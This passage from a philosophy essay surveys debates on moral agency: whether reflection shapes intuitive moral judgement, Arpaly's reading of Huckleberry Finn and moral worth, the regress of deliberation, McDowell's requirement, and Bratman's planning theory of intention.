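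Pendry and Macrae found something similar using a description of an elderly woman called Hilda. Participants who thought they would work with her on a task, and that their chance of a cash prize depended on her, judged her in the least stereotyped way. They were also slower to press a key whenever a light came on, which suggests they were giving more of their attention to Hilda.

These experiments show people interrupting an automatic judgement. Others suggest that reflection can change the automatic response itself. Monteith and Voils compared two groups of people with little prejudice. One group admitted that they sometimes responded to members of stereotyped groups in ways they thought they shouldn't, while the other said they didn't. Both groups rated racist jokes while slightly or heavily distracted. The first group liked the jokes more when heavily distracted than when slightly distracted.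 The second disliked them equally in both conditions, as if disliking them no longer took effort.

Gollwitzer and colleagues asked participants to form a specific plan not to judge elderly people, women or homeless people by stereotypes. Those who formed the plan no longer showed the usual signs that the stereotype had come to mind. A decision made minutes earlier seemed to have changed an automatic process.

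Fine says which groups differed but gives no sample sizes, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable the effects are. Attempts to repeat well-known experiments of this general type, in which a brief cue is meant to influence behaviour, have often failed. The joke experiment also compares people who were already different. The second group might have reasoned themselves out of prejudice or grown up in families where nobody told such jokes. The planning experiment is better evidence that a conscious commitment has effects, though only over a short time.

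Fine also appeals to brain imaging by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who found more activity in a region associated with abstract reasoning when people faced difficult moral dilemmas than when they faced easy ones. In one difficult dilemma, people had to decide whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers wouldn't find and kill a whole group. Fine notes that the activity could reflect people justifying a decision they had already made, but she thinks this unlikely because nobody had asked them to justify anything, and because activity was greater when they accepted the harm for the sake of the greater good. Other evidence from Greene's programme has weakened. Mackenzie reports a reanalysis of earlier reaction times, which Greene had taken to show people overriding their emotions. The difference in reaction times came from a few cases that almost everyone condemned very quickly,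 such as leaving an accident victim by the road to protect one's car upholstery, and it disappeared without those cases.

In research that Fine cites, over 90% of people reported a gap between how they would respond to a stereotyped group and how they should. This is some evidence against Haidt's view, since someone who merely defended her own reactions wouldn't report that they fell short. But noticing a gap is only part of responding to reasons, and the figure doesn't measure how often people close it.

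### Kennett and Fine's answer

Kennett and Fine combine this evidence with their claim that real moral judgements require a capacity for reflective shaping and endorsement. Haidt defines a moral judgement more broadly, as an evaluation of someone's actions or character as good or bad by a culture's standards of virtue. A person could make such a judgement without being able to ask whether those standards were any good.

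Kennett and Fine's claim concerns a capacity, so it leaves room for fast judgements. A nurse can see at once that a colleague is being cruel to a patient, and her judgement is genuine as long as she could revise it on learning, say, that the patient had asked for the painful procedure. Haidt could therefore be right that most moral judgements are quick and effortless without refuting Kennett and Fine. He would refute them if people lacked this capacity or if it never had any influence. They read the evidence as showing that deliberate processes interact with intuitions in complex ways, constraining how intuitions arise and what effect they have.

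If a small child condemns cruelty without being able to reflect on the judgement, Kennett and Fine can say that it isn't a real moral judgement, and Haidt can say that it is. This disagreement may be partly about the word "real", but it also concerns how morality differs from social conformity. Mackenzie, citing the philosopher Daniel Jacobson, objects that Haidt has trouble distinguishing the two. If moral knowledge were only a trained ability to have the same intuitions as one's neighbours, the Venetians' shared intuitions about forks would have counted as moral knowledge. Someone who can ask whether the fork harms anybody at least has a way to find out that her neighbours are wrong.

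Mackenzie also thinks the whole exchange takes too narrow a view of reflection. Haidt and Greene mostly study snap judgements about other people in invented situations. In ordinary life, people reflect over weeks on their own commitments and what their feelings mean, and they use imagination and emotion as well as principles. If she is right, the experiments on stereotypes test only a small part of what responders do.

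### Levy's objection and the education of intuitions

In *The wisdom of the pack*, Levy (2006) grants that people can bring their automatic judgements into line with their considered ones, but replies that Haidt's argument applies just as well to considered judgements. If a man suppresses a stereotype because he judges that stereotyping is unfair, that judgement may come from another gut feeling. Control by a higher-order judgement is rational only if that judgement is itself rational.

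One of Fine's own examples supports him. Pressly and Devine found that participants thought it unacceptable to stereotype African Americans but had no strong objection to stereotyping skinheads. They judged the skinheads by the stereotype. With African Americans they overcorrected, judging a man they knew to be African American in a less stereotyped way than other participants judged a man whose race they didn't know. The participants controlled themselves skilfully, but in line with norms they already held. The result gives no evidence that they had asked why one group deserved more care than the other.

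Defenders of reason can reply that earlier reasoning educates our intuitions, an idea Sauer develops into a rationalist theory of moral judgement. A chess master sees a good move at once because of years of study, and a person may see at once that a joke is cruel because she once thought hard about such jokes. Reasoning that comes too late to affect one judgement can still help shape later ones. A man who has to defend his laughter to a friend, and finds that he can't, may not laugh the next time.

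This answers the charge that a fast judgement must be unreasoned, but it doesn't fully answer Levy, who can ask the same question about the earlier reasoning. Feelings can also change through causes other than reasoning, as they did with table manners. To conclude that reasoning produced an intuition, we would need evidence that the reasoning came first and that the intuition would have been different without it.

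Levy's own solution is to look for rationality in a whole community rather than in one person. He suggests that moral knowledge comes from the community's debate, and that individuals receive it through testimony, much as most of us know about germs without having done the experiments. This may explain how moral beliefs can be rational, but it helps less with moral agency, because a person could accept the results of the debate without being able to take part in it.

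Levy's objection does the most damage if rational control requires some final judgement that no gut feeling has influenced. Jones's account doesn't require such a judgement. It requires that the agent would stop trusting any feeling or judgement, including a higher-order one, if she had good grounds to do so. She may well rely on further intuitions to detect those grounds, but she can still question and reject any of those intuitions in turn.

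### Kennett's argument from autism

*Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (Kennett, 2002) argues that moral agents need a concern to act on reasons, which Kennett calls "reverence for reason", but don't need empathy. David Hume's followers often treat empathy as the source of moral concern, so on their view the capacity to reflect might be useless for morality without some feeling for others. Kennett starts from the claim that autistic people have difficulty with empathy. Since many of them are conscientious, think carefully about what they owe to others and try to live by the answer, she concludes that empathy can't be necessary for moral agency. Psychopaths often read other people well but lack the concern she describes, because they don't care about the reasons they find.

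Scholten van Aschat (2025) sets out the main replies to Kennett in *Modern sentimentalism is generally 'Kantian rationalism in sentimentalist clothes'*. One is that a person may follow rules consistently only because they love rules. Keeping a promise because one likes order looks no more moral than alphabetising one's books. So Kennett needs evidence beyond consistent behaviour that autistic people care about what justifies a rule.

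The philosopher Victoria McGeer explains the same conduct differently. She thinks that moral motivation depends on emotion, but that empathic concern is only one of the emotions that can supply it. Some people may care deeply about structure and order, and they can be moved to do what is right by subordinating their own desires to larger ends. The philosopher Heidi Maibom objects that McGeer then relies on people's rational ability to recognise the right ends as reasons, which is close to Kennett's original view. Scholten van Aschat suspects that the objection also applies to other theories that treat emotion as the main factor, including Maibom's.

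Kennett's picture of autism is also open to criticism. Psychologists distinguish *cognitive empathy*, working out what someone else thinks and feels, from *affective empathy*, being moved by it. Autistic people are usually said to have trouble with cognitive empathy, and psychopaths to lack affective empathy. If so, a follower of Hume can say that autistic people are moral agents because other people's suffering moves them once they know about it. Whether autistic people feel less for others is disputed, and they differ greatly from one another. Shaun Nichols holds that moral thought needs only a minimal ability to understand other minds, which autistic people may well have. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that the misunderstanding is mutual, since non-autistic people are also bad at reading autistic people.

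These criticisms remove much of the support Kennett hoped to get from autism, because we can no longer assume that the people in her examples lack the feelings in question. But they don't show that her positive claim is false, since an agent who felt for others but never cared whether a feeling gave it a good reason would still lack something that reason responders have.

### Being answerable to others

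McGeer and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2015 that other people help to sustain a person's capacity to respond to reasons. On their view, responsible agents are sensitive both to reasons and to the expectations of an audience, who may see some reasons more clearly than they do. When a colleague tells the nurse that she should have checked the wristband, he treats her as someone who could have checked it, and his complaint helps her to do so in future. Blame can therefore be appropriate even when a person was only weakly sensitive to a reason, because it helps to strengthen that sensitivity.

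Fine describes an experiment that fits this idea. Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock showed participants a film of a teenager being brutally beaten, then asked them to judge defendants in unrelated negligence cases. The angry participants were harsher than people who had watched a neutral film, and took less notice of mitigating circumstances. Angry participants who expected to explain their judgements to a researcher overcame the effect. The experiment shows that answerability can improve a judgement on one occasion. McGeer and Pettit need the further claim that repeated occasions build and maintain the capacity.

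*Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* uses autism to question how much a responder needs an audience. The paper cites evidence that autistic people are no more likely than others to behave immorally or criminally, despite their difficulties with social feedback. They generally care about being able to justify their actions, but depend less on other people's approval of particular judgements. The paper also notes that audiences can be corrupt. On a ward where everyone signs for checks that nobody has done, the nurse's colleagues will praise her if she keeps up and resent her if she slows them down. Applying the rule consistently, and even a little rigidly, gives someone some protection against such colleagues. The paper therefore recommends that McGeer's account explicitly allow for consistent rule-following alongside sensitivity to an audience.

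## Whether acting for a moral reason requires reflection

A nurse who goes on checking wristbands after her colleagues have stopped believes that she is doing the right thing, but some people act well while believing that they are acting badly. If such a person is motivated by the same reason that makes the action right, they are doing more than tracking a reason, but they don't think that reason justifies what they do. Their action has no obvious place in Jones's division between reason trackers and reason responders.

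### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a boy of thirteen or fourteen, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Everyone Huck knows thinks that helping a slave escape is stealing, and it never occurs to him to doubt this. He asks himself what Jim's owner, Miss Watson, ever did to deserve being stolen from. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and decides to report him. When he gets a perfect opportunity, he can't go through with it. He tricks men hunting for runaways into thinking that the man on the raft is his father and has smallpox. Afterwards he calls himself weak and decides that being good is too much trouble.

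Jonathan Bennett made the story famous among philosophers in 1974. He read it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which all of Huck's principles favour turning Jim in and only his feelings oppose it. In *Moral Worth*, Nomy Arpaly (2002) takes Bennett to mean that Huck is too soft-hearted to bear seeing a man in chains. If so, his reaction is like our fondness for animals with big eyes. It does some good on this occasion, but Huck isn't acting for a reason.

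Arpaly reads the case differently. On the raft, Huck keeps noticing that Jim talks like him, knows the same things and shares his superstitions. He never draws any conclusion from this, but he treats Jim more and more as a friend, and once surprises himself by apologising to him. When he has the chance to hand Jim over, he is reluctant largely because he has come to see Jim as a person. Helping Jim is right because Jim is a person. So Huck acts for the right reason, though he doesn't know that it is the right reason or even that he is acting on it. His actions are better than his opinions, unlike those of someone with liberal opinions who crosses the road to avoid people of another race.

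This reading requires Huck to perceive something without realising that he perceives it. Arpaly had argued in 2000 that this is quite common. For example, a wife may find that her husband's confession of an affair hardly surprises her.

A later episode in the novel also counts against the idea that Huck is merely squeamish. He writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is, then remembers their journey together and tears it up. He could have posted the letter without watching anything unpleasant. But the philosophical argument requires only that someone could act as Arpaly describes, whatever Twain intended.

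### Concern for what is right and for what makes it right

Suppose one nurse withholds penicillin because she wants to do the right thing, and another withholds it because the drug would harm the patient. Philosophers call the first nurse's motive concern for morality *de dicto*, or concern for rightness as such. The second nurse's concern is *de re*, because she cares about the feature that in fact makes the action right. Most good people have both, so the two motives are hard to tell apart.

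In *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly offers a test case with two people who have so far always acted well, Diana, who has only *de dicto* concern, and Deirdre, who has only *de re* concern. A clever teacher convinces them both that morality requires something they have rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre still refuses and says that if refusing is wrong, she doesn't want to be right.

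Arpaly thinks that *de re* concern gives an action *moral worth*, meaning that the agent deserves moral praise for it. One of her examples is Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He does what is right out of *de dicto* concern, but he deserves no credit because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong. So *de dicto* concern isn't sufficient for moral worth. Huck's case is meant to show that it isn't necessary either.

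Arpaly makes praise depend on how deep a person's concern is, as well as on what it is for. The Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels complained in his diaries about attacks of compassion, which he treated as weakness. Arpaly imagines that one evening Goebbels is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if his reasons were the same as Huck's, he would deserve hardly any praise, because he normally overcomes this compassion with ease. Huck's concern for Jim is strong enough to overcome his convictions even when he isn't tired.

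Sliwa (2015), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, defends the opposite view, that a morally worthy action requires both a concern to do right and knowledge that the action is right. Huck lacks this knowledge. Sliwa's example of Jean shows why the requirement is appealing. Jean did right by driving her friend, but partly by luck, since she would have done so even if it meant abandoning a small child.

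Arpaly discusses a similar case in which she cheers up a sad student by telling him, truthfully, that someone liked his work. She would have said so even if it were false. She suggests that her benevolence might earn partial credit, since morality is partly about people's wellbeing, but not full credit, since she isn't properly sensitive to the student's autonomy. We could say the same about Jean. To act well without relying on luck, Jean would need to care about the child as well as her friend, but it isn't obvious that she would also need to think her action was right.

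Arpaly argues that it is inconsistent to say that both kinds of concern can give an action moral worth. If *de dicto* concern earns praise, someone who acts wrongly from it because of an honest mistake about morality should escape blame. Moral mistakes would then excuse people as factual mistakes do. But factual mistakes can also cancel praise. If Eve gives Sasha vitamins while believing they are poison, she earns no credit for helping him. By the same logic, Huck would earn no credit for helping Jim, because he believes he is doing wrong.

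The comparison between Eve and Huck is open to question, because Huck's mistake leaves his good motive in place while Eve's rules hers out. She thinks the pills are poison, so she can't be giving them to Sasha because they are good for him. Someone who credits both kinds of concern could say that Eve deserves no praise because she lacks the good motive, not because her belief is false. The argument is also only about combining the two views, so a defender of Huck can hold that only *de re* concern matters.

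### The regress of deliberation

Arpaly and the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argued in 2012 that we must sometimes act for a reason without deliberating first. This rules out a stricter view than Sliwa's, on which acting for a reason always requires deliberating first. They point out that deliberating is itself voluntary. The nurse can start, put off or stop thinking about whether to call the doctor. They also assume that we have reasons for everything we do voluntarily. The nurse starts thinking about the call, for instance, because the patient is breathing fast.

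Acting for a reason cannot always require prior deliberation. If it did, the nurse would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate about the call, and before that she would have to deliberate again, so she would never make the call. Some processes must therefore let us think and act for reasons without deliberating and without choosing to start them. Arpaly and Schroeder say that once we accept that these processes exist, we can see that they are everywhere. Deliberation helps in difficult situations, but we rely on these more basic processes to deliberate.

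The regress might stop if the first piece of deliberation just happens, for no reason, but then the nurse's call would count as done for a reason because of a process that was not itself done for a reason. If that is possible, it is hard to see why the call needed any deliberation behind it.

Arpaly and Schroeder extend the argument to views that appeal only to deliberation a person could carry out. Suppose the nurse's call is an action for a reason only because she could have deliberated about it. That possible deliberation would also have to be for reasons, which would require further possible deliberation, and so on. The nurse can still make the call, since nobody has to do all this thinking, but the view never explains what makes anything an action for a reason.

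This is a serious problem for anyone who explains what it is to act for a reason in terms of the capacity to deliberate. Jones doesn't need that explanation, because she uses that capacity to classify agents, not individual actions.

The argument also doesn't rule out every view that requires a judgement. Perhaps the nurse has to recognise the fast breathing as a reason but needn't deliberate about it. If recognising a reason is more like seeing than like acting voluntarily, she doesn't need a reason to do it, and the regress never starts. Schlosser's *Taking Something as a Reason for Action* defends a view of this kind, on which acting for reasons involves taking something as a reason but needn't follow the deliberative model.

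Korsgaard faces a more specific difficulty because she thinks that someone who acts for a reason must be guided by recognising it. She tries to prevent a regress by appealing to principles that anyone must follow to act at all. *Acting for a Reason and Following a Principle* argues that this leads to a dilemma. If following these principles also requires guidance by something the agent recognises, the regress continues. If it doesn't, she loses her rationale for requiring such guidance when someone acts for an ordinary reason.

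### Skill in place of judgement

If neither deliberation nor judgement connects a reason to an action, something else must distinguish acting for the reason from merely acting in accordance with it. On competence accounts, the difference is skill. A beginner and a good archer may both hit the target, but only the good archer's hit results from her skill. Similarly, a person acts for a normative reason when her action manifests a competence in using reasons of that sort. Susanne Mantel developed such an account in her 2018 book *Determined by Reasons*, and Safaei's proposal about know-how is of the same kind.

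In his dissertation, Lord (2013) defines rationality as responding correctly to the reasons one possesses. To possess a reason, a person must be in a position to know the relevant fact and be disposed to treat it as a reason. To respond correctly, she must also act or believe *for* that reason. Suppose a man sees you yawn, which is good evidence that you slept badly. He believes that you slept badly, but only because it is Tuesday and he thinks, without grounds, that you never sleep well on Mondays. He possesses a good reason and has the belief it supports, but he does not hold the belief for that reason.

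A competence account can explain Huck's action without crediting him with a judgement he didn't make. He has learned how to be a friend, and part of that skill is treating someone's need for help as a reason to help. But simple machines have dispositions too. The ward's dispenser is disposed to lock when it finds a matching allergy, so we need to explain why it isn't also exercising a competence with reasons.

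Hofmann (2024) answers in *Rationality and Reflection* that a person possesses a reason only if she knows or genuinely perceives the relevant fact. Presumably the dispenser neither knows nor perceives anything. The person doesn't also have to know that the fact is a reason, so Hofmann's view of rationality has two layers. At the first, people respond skilfully to facts they are aware of. At the second, they also know that these facts are reasons, but many rational responses lack this knowledge. Small children and some animals could have only the first layer. The philosopher Mark Rowlands calls such beings moral subjects rather than moral agents.

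Hofmann supports the appeal to skill with a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts some premises, and also accepts that they imply a conclusion, but won't draw it. Achilles keeps adding premises, and the tortoise accepts each one but still won't draw the conclusion. Hofmann concludes that the tortoise must lack something like know-how, since another belief wouldn't help.

The philosopher Eric Marcus, in *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same puzzle. If we gave the tortoise a mechanism that made him believe the conclusion once the list was long enough, the belief would just happen to him, and he wouldn't have inferred it. Marcus describes finding money missing from his wallet and realising that his son must be stealing again. Given what he takes the facts to be, there is nothing else for him to believe. He thinks that in such cases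 recognising the reason is already responding to it, and that a thinker can do this only if she is conscious of the relevant beliefs as her own.

Marcus and Hofmann disagree less about Huck than they seem to. Marcus says that he is describing only some of what philosophers call reasoning, and he sets aside the cleverness that makes border collies better than basset hounds at getting out of trouble. His argument supports the claim that responding to reasons *as* reasons is different in kind from what a skilled animal does, but it doesn't show that the animal, or Huck, acts for no reason. Marcus's idea of a fragmented mind, in which a person fails to put two of her beliefs together, also fits Huck fairly well, because Huck sees Jim as a person and believes that Jim is property but never connects the two thoughts.

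### McDowell's requirement

The philosopher John McDowell holds that responding rationally to a reason means responding to it as a reason, which requires the ability to recognise it as one. Hofmann explains that McDowell accepts that people often don't stop to do this, but requires that they have "the capacity to step back and assess whether putative reasons warrant action or belief." This is close to Korsgaard's reflective distance, except that a person can meet the requirement without using the capacity on the occasion in question.

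Hofmann first asks why an unused capacity should matter. A bridge is safe partly because it could carry a heavy load, even if no heavy load ever crosses it. But a football team wins by scoring goals, not by being able to score them. McDowell needs to show that responding to a reason is more like being safe than like winning, and Hofmann finds no argument for this in McDowell's work.

Hofmann's main argument concerns perception. Suppose the nurse sees a grey capsule and believes it is grey. Her belief depends on visual processing that she can't observe. If that processing had gone wrong, a blue capsule might have looked grey, and she would have formed the same belief in the same way. Hofmann infers that even when her eyesight is working properly, she can't tell by introspection that she is genuinely seeing the colour. If her reason for the belief is that she genuinely sees the capsule to be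 grey, she can't recognise that reason for what it is.

She could ask a colleague, but then she couldn't learn a colour by sight without someone else's testimony. She could also rely on knowing that the light is good, but she would have to learn that by perception too, which raises the same problem. Hofmann then considers whether her reason could be the fact that the capsule is grey, rather than her seeing that it is. But to recognise this fact as one of her reasons, she would already have to know that the capsule is grey, and a fact can't be her reason for believing that same fact. He concludes that McDowell's requirement would rule out a great deal of ordinary knowledge.

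McDowell would resist the first step. A very drunk man may be convinced that he is sober, but it doesn't follow that a sober man can't know he is sober. Likewise, even if the nurse can't detect an illusion when she has one, she may still be able to know she is seeing properly when she is. So whether Hofmann's argument succeeds depends on a long-running dispute about perception.

It also has less force for moral reasons for action than for beliefs about colour. The nurse already knows about the allergy, and she has to recognise that it counts against giving the drug. Hofmann grants that this kind of background knowledge, about what would be a reason for what, is easy to have. He thinks the difficulty lies in knowing that one has actually perceived the fact.

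Huck is the better counterexample for moral reasons. If Arpaly is right, Huck helps Jim because Jim is a person, but he can't recognise this as the reason for helping him, because he doesn't realise that it moves him and his upbringing keeps him from seeing its importance. He still has a general capacity to step back and assess reasons, which he uses for much of the journey. So he is a counterexample if McDowell means that an agent must be able to recognise the particular reason she acts on, but not if the general capacity is enough.

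A defender of the stronger requirement could say instead that Huck acts out of loyalty. Huck believes that one should be loyal to friends, but thinks that Miss Watson's property rights outweigh this. If he acts out of loyalty, he recognises his reason as a reason and is wrong only about its weight. His case would then show that someone can act for a moral reason without judging the action right overall, which is enough to refute Sliwa if we think he deserves praise. But it wouldn't show that someone can act for a moral reason without recognising it as a reason at all.

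Another of Arpaly's characters, Ted, is even easier for McDowell to accommodate. Ted thinks drinking is immoral but buys his friend Clarissa a drink because she is in crisis and needs to relax and talk. He would happily tell anyone why he did it. He recognises her distress as a reason but doesn't classify it as a moral one. So not everyone who acts well against his own moral beliefs is unreflective, and Ted could easily be a reason responder in Jones's sense.

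### What Huck has that a mere tracker lacks

Huck can't put what he sees in Jim into words, but he is much more than a reason tracker. He has the concepts of right and wrong, he looks for a justification and notices that he hasn't found one, and he blames himself afterwards. He also thinks of himself as someone with a past and a future. He remembers what Jim did for him on the river, and when he tears up the letter he expects to go to hell for it. He therefore seems to have most of the abilities Jones requires of a reason responder, though he uses them badly.

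His case therefore supports only the claim that an action can have moral worth even if the agent doesn't judge it right. It doesn't show that someone who could never make such a judgement could be a moral agent. Arpaly might reply that if Huck's reflection did nothing to produce the good action, it is odd to insist that he must be capable of it. Hofmann's examples suggest an answer. Whether an action deserves praise depends on what actually moved the person, just as the result of a football match depends on what happened in the game. But whether someone is the sort of being we can hold to account depends on what she is able to do, and in that respect it is like the safety of a bridge. Hofmann also suggests that the ability to recognise one's reasons may matter for accountability, since we often hold people responsible for what they were in a position to know.

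If a bloodhound led the slave catchers to Jim, it would do him terrible harm, but nobody would blame it. If Huck had handed Jim over, we could have blamed him, though perhaps less than an adult who had grown up among people who opposed slavery. Unlike the dog, Huck could have asked why Miss Watson's claim should count for more than Jim's, even though he never did.

Not everyone accepts that accountability depends on this ability. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes popular views that hold people responsible for any conduct that reveals what they truly value, whether or not they endorse those values or even know about them. A supporter could say that we excuse the bloodhound because it doesn't know what slavery is, so leading the men to Jim reveals no ill will or indifference towards him. The missing capacity would then be understanding rather than reflection.

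To separate the two explanations, we would need an agent that understood what slavery would do to Jim and cared about him as much as Huck does, but could never ask whether it ought to care. Such an agent could act for a moral reason on Arpaly's account. It is much less clear what it would mean to ask this agent to justify itself, since it couldn't consider whether its concern was a good guide to action. Arpaly also admits that good deliberation matters in practice. People who can't tell their virtues from their vices are likely to try to make themselves worse, and some right actions, such as voting well, are very hard to perform on good feelings alone.

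## Planning and the kinds of self-representation it uses

Huck twice decides to give Jim up but doesn't do it either time. To call the patient's family at seven, as she promised, the night nurse has to keep to her decision through a night of other work. The best-known account of how people keep to their decisions over time is the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory of intention (1987), which treats intentions as parts of incomplete plans. We can also use his theory to ask how much an agent has to represent about itself in order to plan.

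### How a plan works

Planning agency is agency organised by intentions about the future that guide and limit later deliberation. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why people bother with such intentions when they could decide what to do as each moment arrives. One answer is that deliberation takes time, which we may not have when we need to act. The other is that we need to coordinate each of our actions with our other actions and with what other people do. The nurse may be dealing with an emergency at five to seven, and the family needs to know when to wait by the telephone.

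An intention is more than a strong desire. The nurse can want to call at seven and also want to be asleep then, knowing she can't do both, but she can't sensibly intend both. Most philosophers, including Bratman, treat an intention about the future as a state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a rival view, defended by Michael Thompson, on which intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it. On this view, the nurse who intends at midnight to call the family at seven is already, in a very thin sense, calling them. One difficulty is that people make mistakes. A man who has taken a wrong turn can still intend to walk home by the shortest route, but it is odd to say that he is on the way to doing so.

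The nurse's plan starts with large gaps. She has decided to call at seven, but not which telephone to use or what to say. Since she intends to call, she has to work out how. She needs the daughter's number, which is in an office that closes at midnight, and a blood result that the family will ask about. Her intention also rules out conflicting options. When a colleague on another ward asks for help at seven, she says she can come at quarter past, without weighing his needs against the family's from scratch. In Bratman's own example, he plans to fly home on Sunday evening and to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he can't take the afternoon limousine to the airport and only has to compare the taxi with the bus.

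Bratman thinks this kind of reasoning is subject to norms. *Consistency* requires the nurse's plans to fit with one another and with what she believes, so she shouldn't plan to call at seven if she believes the telephones will be off until eight. *Means-end coherence* requires her to fill in the plan in time. At ten in the evening she needn't know what she will say, but if midnight is approaching and she still doesn't intend to fetch the number, she has failed to meet this norm. *Stability* requires her not to keep reconsidering whether to call. If she did so every half hour, she would lose most of the benefit of having decided.

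These norms are not moral ones. A burglar who plans to break in at seven also has to keep his plans consistent, find a crowbar in time and avoid dithering. The nurse's promise gives her a moral reason to call, and the family could complain if she didn't, but nobody could complain if she dropped a plan to have toast. Planning helps her act on the moral reason at the right time, but she had that reason as soon as she promised.

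Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent with limited resources, whose plans reduce the further reasoning it has to do. In *Agency and time*, the philosopher Luca Ferrero (2022) explains that researchers can use such a design to compare styles of planning, from stubborn to capricious. We can therefore describe much of the mechanism without mentioning what planning feels like.

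*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) criticises the theory from the perspective of reinforcement learning, which studies how agents learn from the outcomes of their choices. It questions whether forming an intention comes before planning, ends deliberation, and switches people from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. In the nurse's case, the order does seem looser than the theory suggests. She probably checked that she would be free at seven before promising anything, and if the number had been very hard to get, she might have reconsidered whether calling was the best way to reassure the family. But at some point she still had to stop asking whether to call, and go and fetch the number.

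### When to think again

A stable intention must still be open to revision. Suppose the nurse learns at five in the morning that the daughter is on a long flight with her phone off. The nurse can't rationally intend to make a call she believes is impossible, so she has to reconsider. If she learns instead that the daughter has been awake all night worrying, she has another reason to call and no need to reconsider.

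Other information is harder to deal with. At six the patient's son arrives and says he will be home by eight, and it might be slightly better to let him take the news. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which one has no general reason to act on if it turns out to rest on a mistake. Bratman thinks this comparison ignores the time and effort that reconsidering takes. The nurse would have to make sure the son understood the blood result, and rearrange anything she had planned around the call, while her patients waited. If the effort and delay outweigh the new plan's benefit, she does better not to reconsider. So it can be reasonable for her to carry out a plan that she would reasonably have abandoned if she had stopped to think about it.

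She can't usually calculate whether reconsidering is worth the trouble, because the calculation would also take time. Bratman says people mostly rely on habits of noticing some changes and ignoring others. He counts these habits as reasonable if they serve a person's rational desires well enough in the long run, even if they sometimes lead to bad results. So a reason responder can carry out most of her plans without reflecting on them.

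### Managing oneself and governing oneself

If the nurse knows that by seven she will want only to go home, she could give a colleague her car keys and tell him not to return them until she has called the family. She would then make the call, but she would be doing it to get her keys back.

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) uses Ulysses to distinguish managing oneself over time from governing oneself over time. Ulysses ties himself to the mast so that he can't act on his longing when the sirens call. This is successful self-management, but he doesn't govern himself over time, because the ropes prevent him from governing himself while the sirens are singing. For Bratman, people govern themselves at a given moment when they act on their practical standpoint, roughly where they stand on what matters. To govern themselves over time, they must do this at each relevant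 moment, and their choices must connect with one another.

Jean-Paul Sartre describes a young man who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who can't rank loyalty to one above loyalty to the other. If he decides to stay and later switches, each decision expresses something he values. Bratman calls this "shuffling". He thinks the young man governs himself at each moment but less so over time, because his later choice abandons the earlier one instead of carrying it out.

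He compares the missing connections to those between people who act together. When two friends paint a house together, each intends that they paint it partly by way of the other's intention, and each tries to fit in with how the other is working. In the evening, the nurse intends to call by way of the intention she will have at seven, and at seven she intends to follow through on what she decided in the evening. Unlike the friends, she is one agent, and her intentions in the morning can't influence what she did the night before. The closest social comparison is generations of builders working on the same cathedral.

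This leaves a problem about willpower. If the nurse thinks at seven that it would be better to go home, calling seems to go against her standpoint at that time. Bratman answers that planners usually care about governing their own lives over time. This concern is part of the nurse's standpoint at seven, and it may be strong enough that calling fits her standpoint after all.

Bratman's view doesn't favour sticking to every plan. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, someone can win a large reward just by intending to drink a disgusting toxin later, and she receives it before the time comes to drink. Bratman points out that she would later regret drinking the toxin, whereas people who resist a temptation are usually glad that they did. On his view, governing oneself over time involves acting in line with one's later attitudes as well as one's earlier decisions.

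### Continuing through time and caring about distant times

Some agents are active for long periods without planning anything. Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, gives the example of a pigeon pecking at seeds. The pigeon is concerned only with nearby seeds, but as long as it keeps finding more, an observer can truly say that it spent the morning feeding. The pigeon still benefits from the food later in the day because it doesn't use it all up at once. Yet it needn't have any idea of the morning as a whole. Ferrero calls such beings simple continuous agents, and conjectures that most, perhaps all, non-human organisms are like this. Experiments on planning in animals bear on this conjecture.

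He also imagines the reverse, an agent that exists only for a moment but understands and cares about the distant future. It could choose its single action for its effects years later. But it couldn't guide what happened next, and if its plan had further steps, it would have to hope that other agents took them.

A human planner lasts through time and cares about distant times, but she may think about the future only at the start. Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, describes a driver who compares two highways to the same city, picks one, and then only has to follow the traffic and stay in lane. Building an arch is different, because the builder has to place each stone with the whole arch in mind. If he stops before placing the keystone, the arch may collapse, whereas someone who stops piling up stones early just has a smaller pile.

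A planner's commitments can change, too. She can act only in the present, so her plan always depends on whether she still accepts it when the time comes. According to Ferrero, she can't settle whether to keep the plan by reminding herself that she made it, since people can change enormously and still be the same continuous person. People can also be unified in a stronger sense, by being committed to holding their lives together over time. But a person has that unity only while she keeps accepting the commitment, so she can't use it to prove that she must accept it. Ferrero compares making a plan to sending an invitation to oneself at a later time, which we usually accept without noticing.

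### Whether earlier decisions threaten autonomy

Nefsky and Tenenbaum argue in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy* that acting on an earlier decision poses no special problem for autonomy, though the nurse may seem to be taking orders from her earlier self if she calls at seven simply because she decided to the evening before. In their example, you decide at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch, and at noon you buy one.

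Some philosophers think a decision must give you a new reason to follow through on it. David Velleman links this reason to preserving your autonomy. Sarah Paul suggests that each time you abandon a decision, you get evidence that your decisions don't determine what you do, which weakens your ability to rely on them. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that if you chose a burrito because it would be delicious, you would then be eating it partly to protect your powers of decision.

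They add that you can coerce someone by giving him a new reason, as a robber does with a threat. Appealing to a requirement of rationality instead of a reason doesn't avoid this. Suppose your neighbour is determined to clean his whole house, and you scatter your dirty laundry over his floor and block the exits so that he can't get rid of it. Means-end coherence now requires him to wash your clothes or give up his project, but you haven't respected his autonomy.

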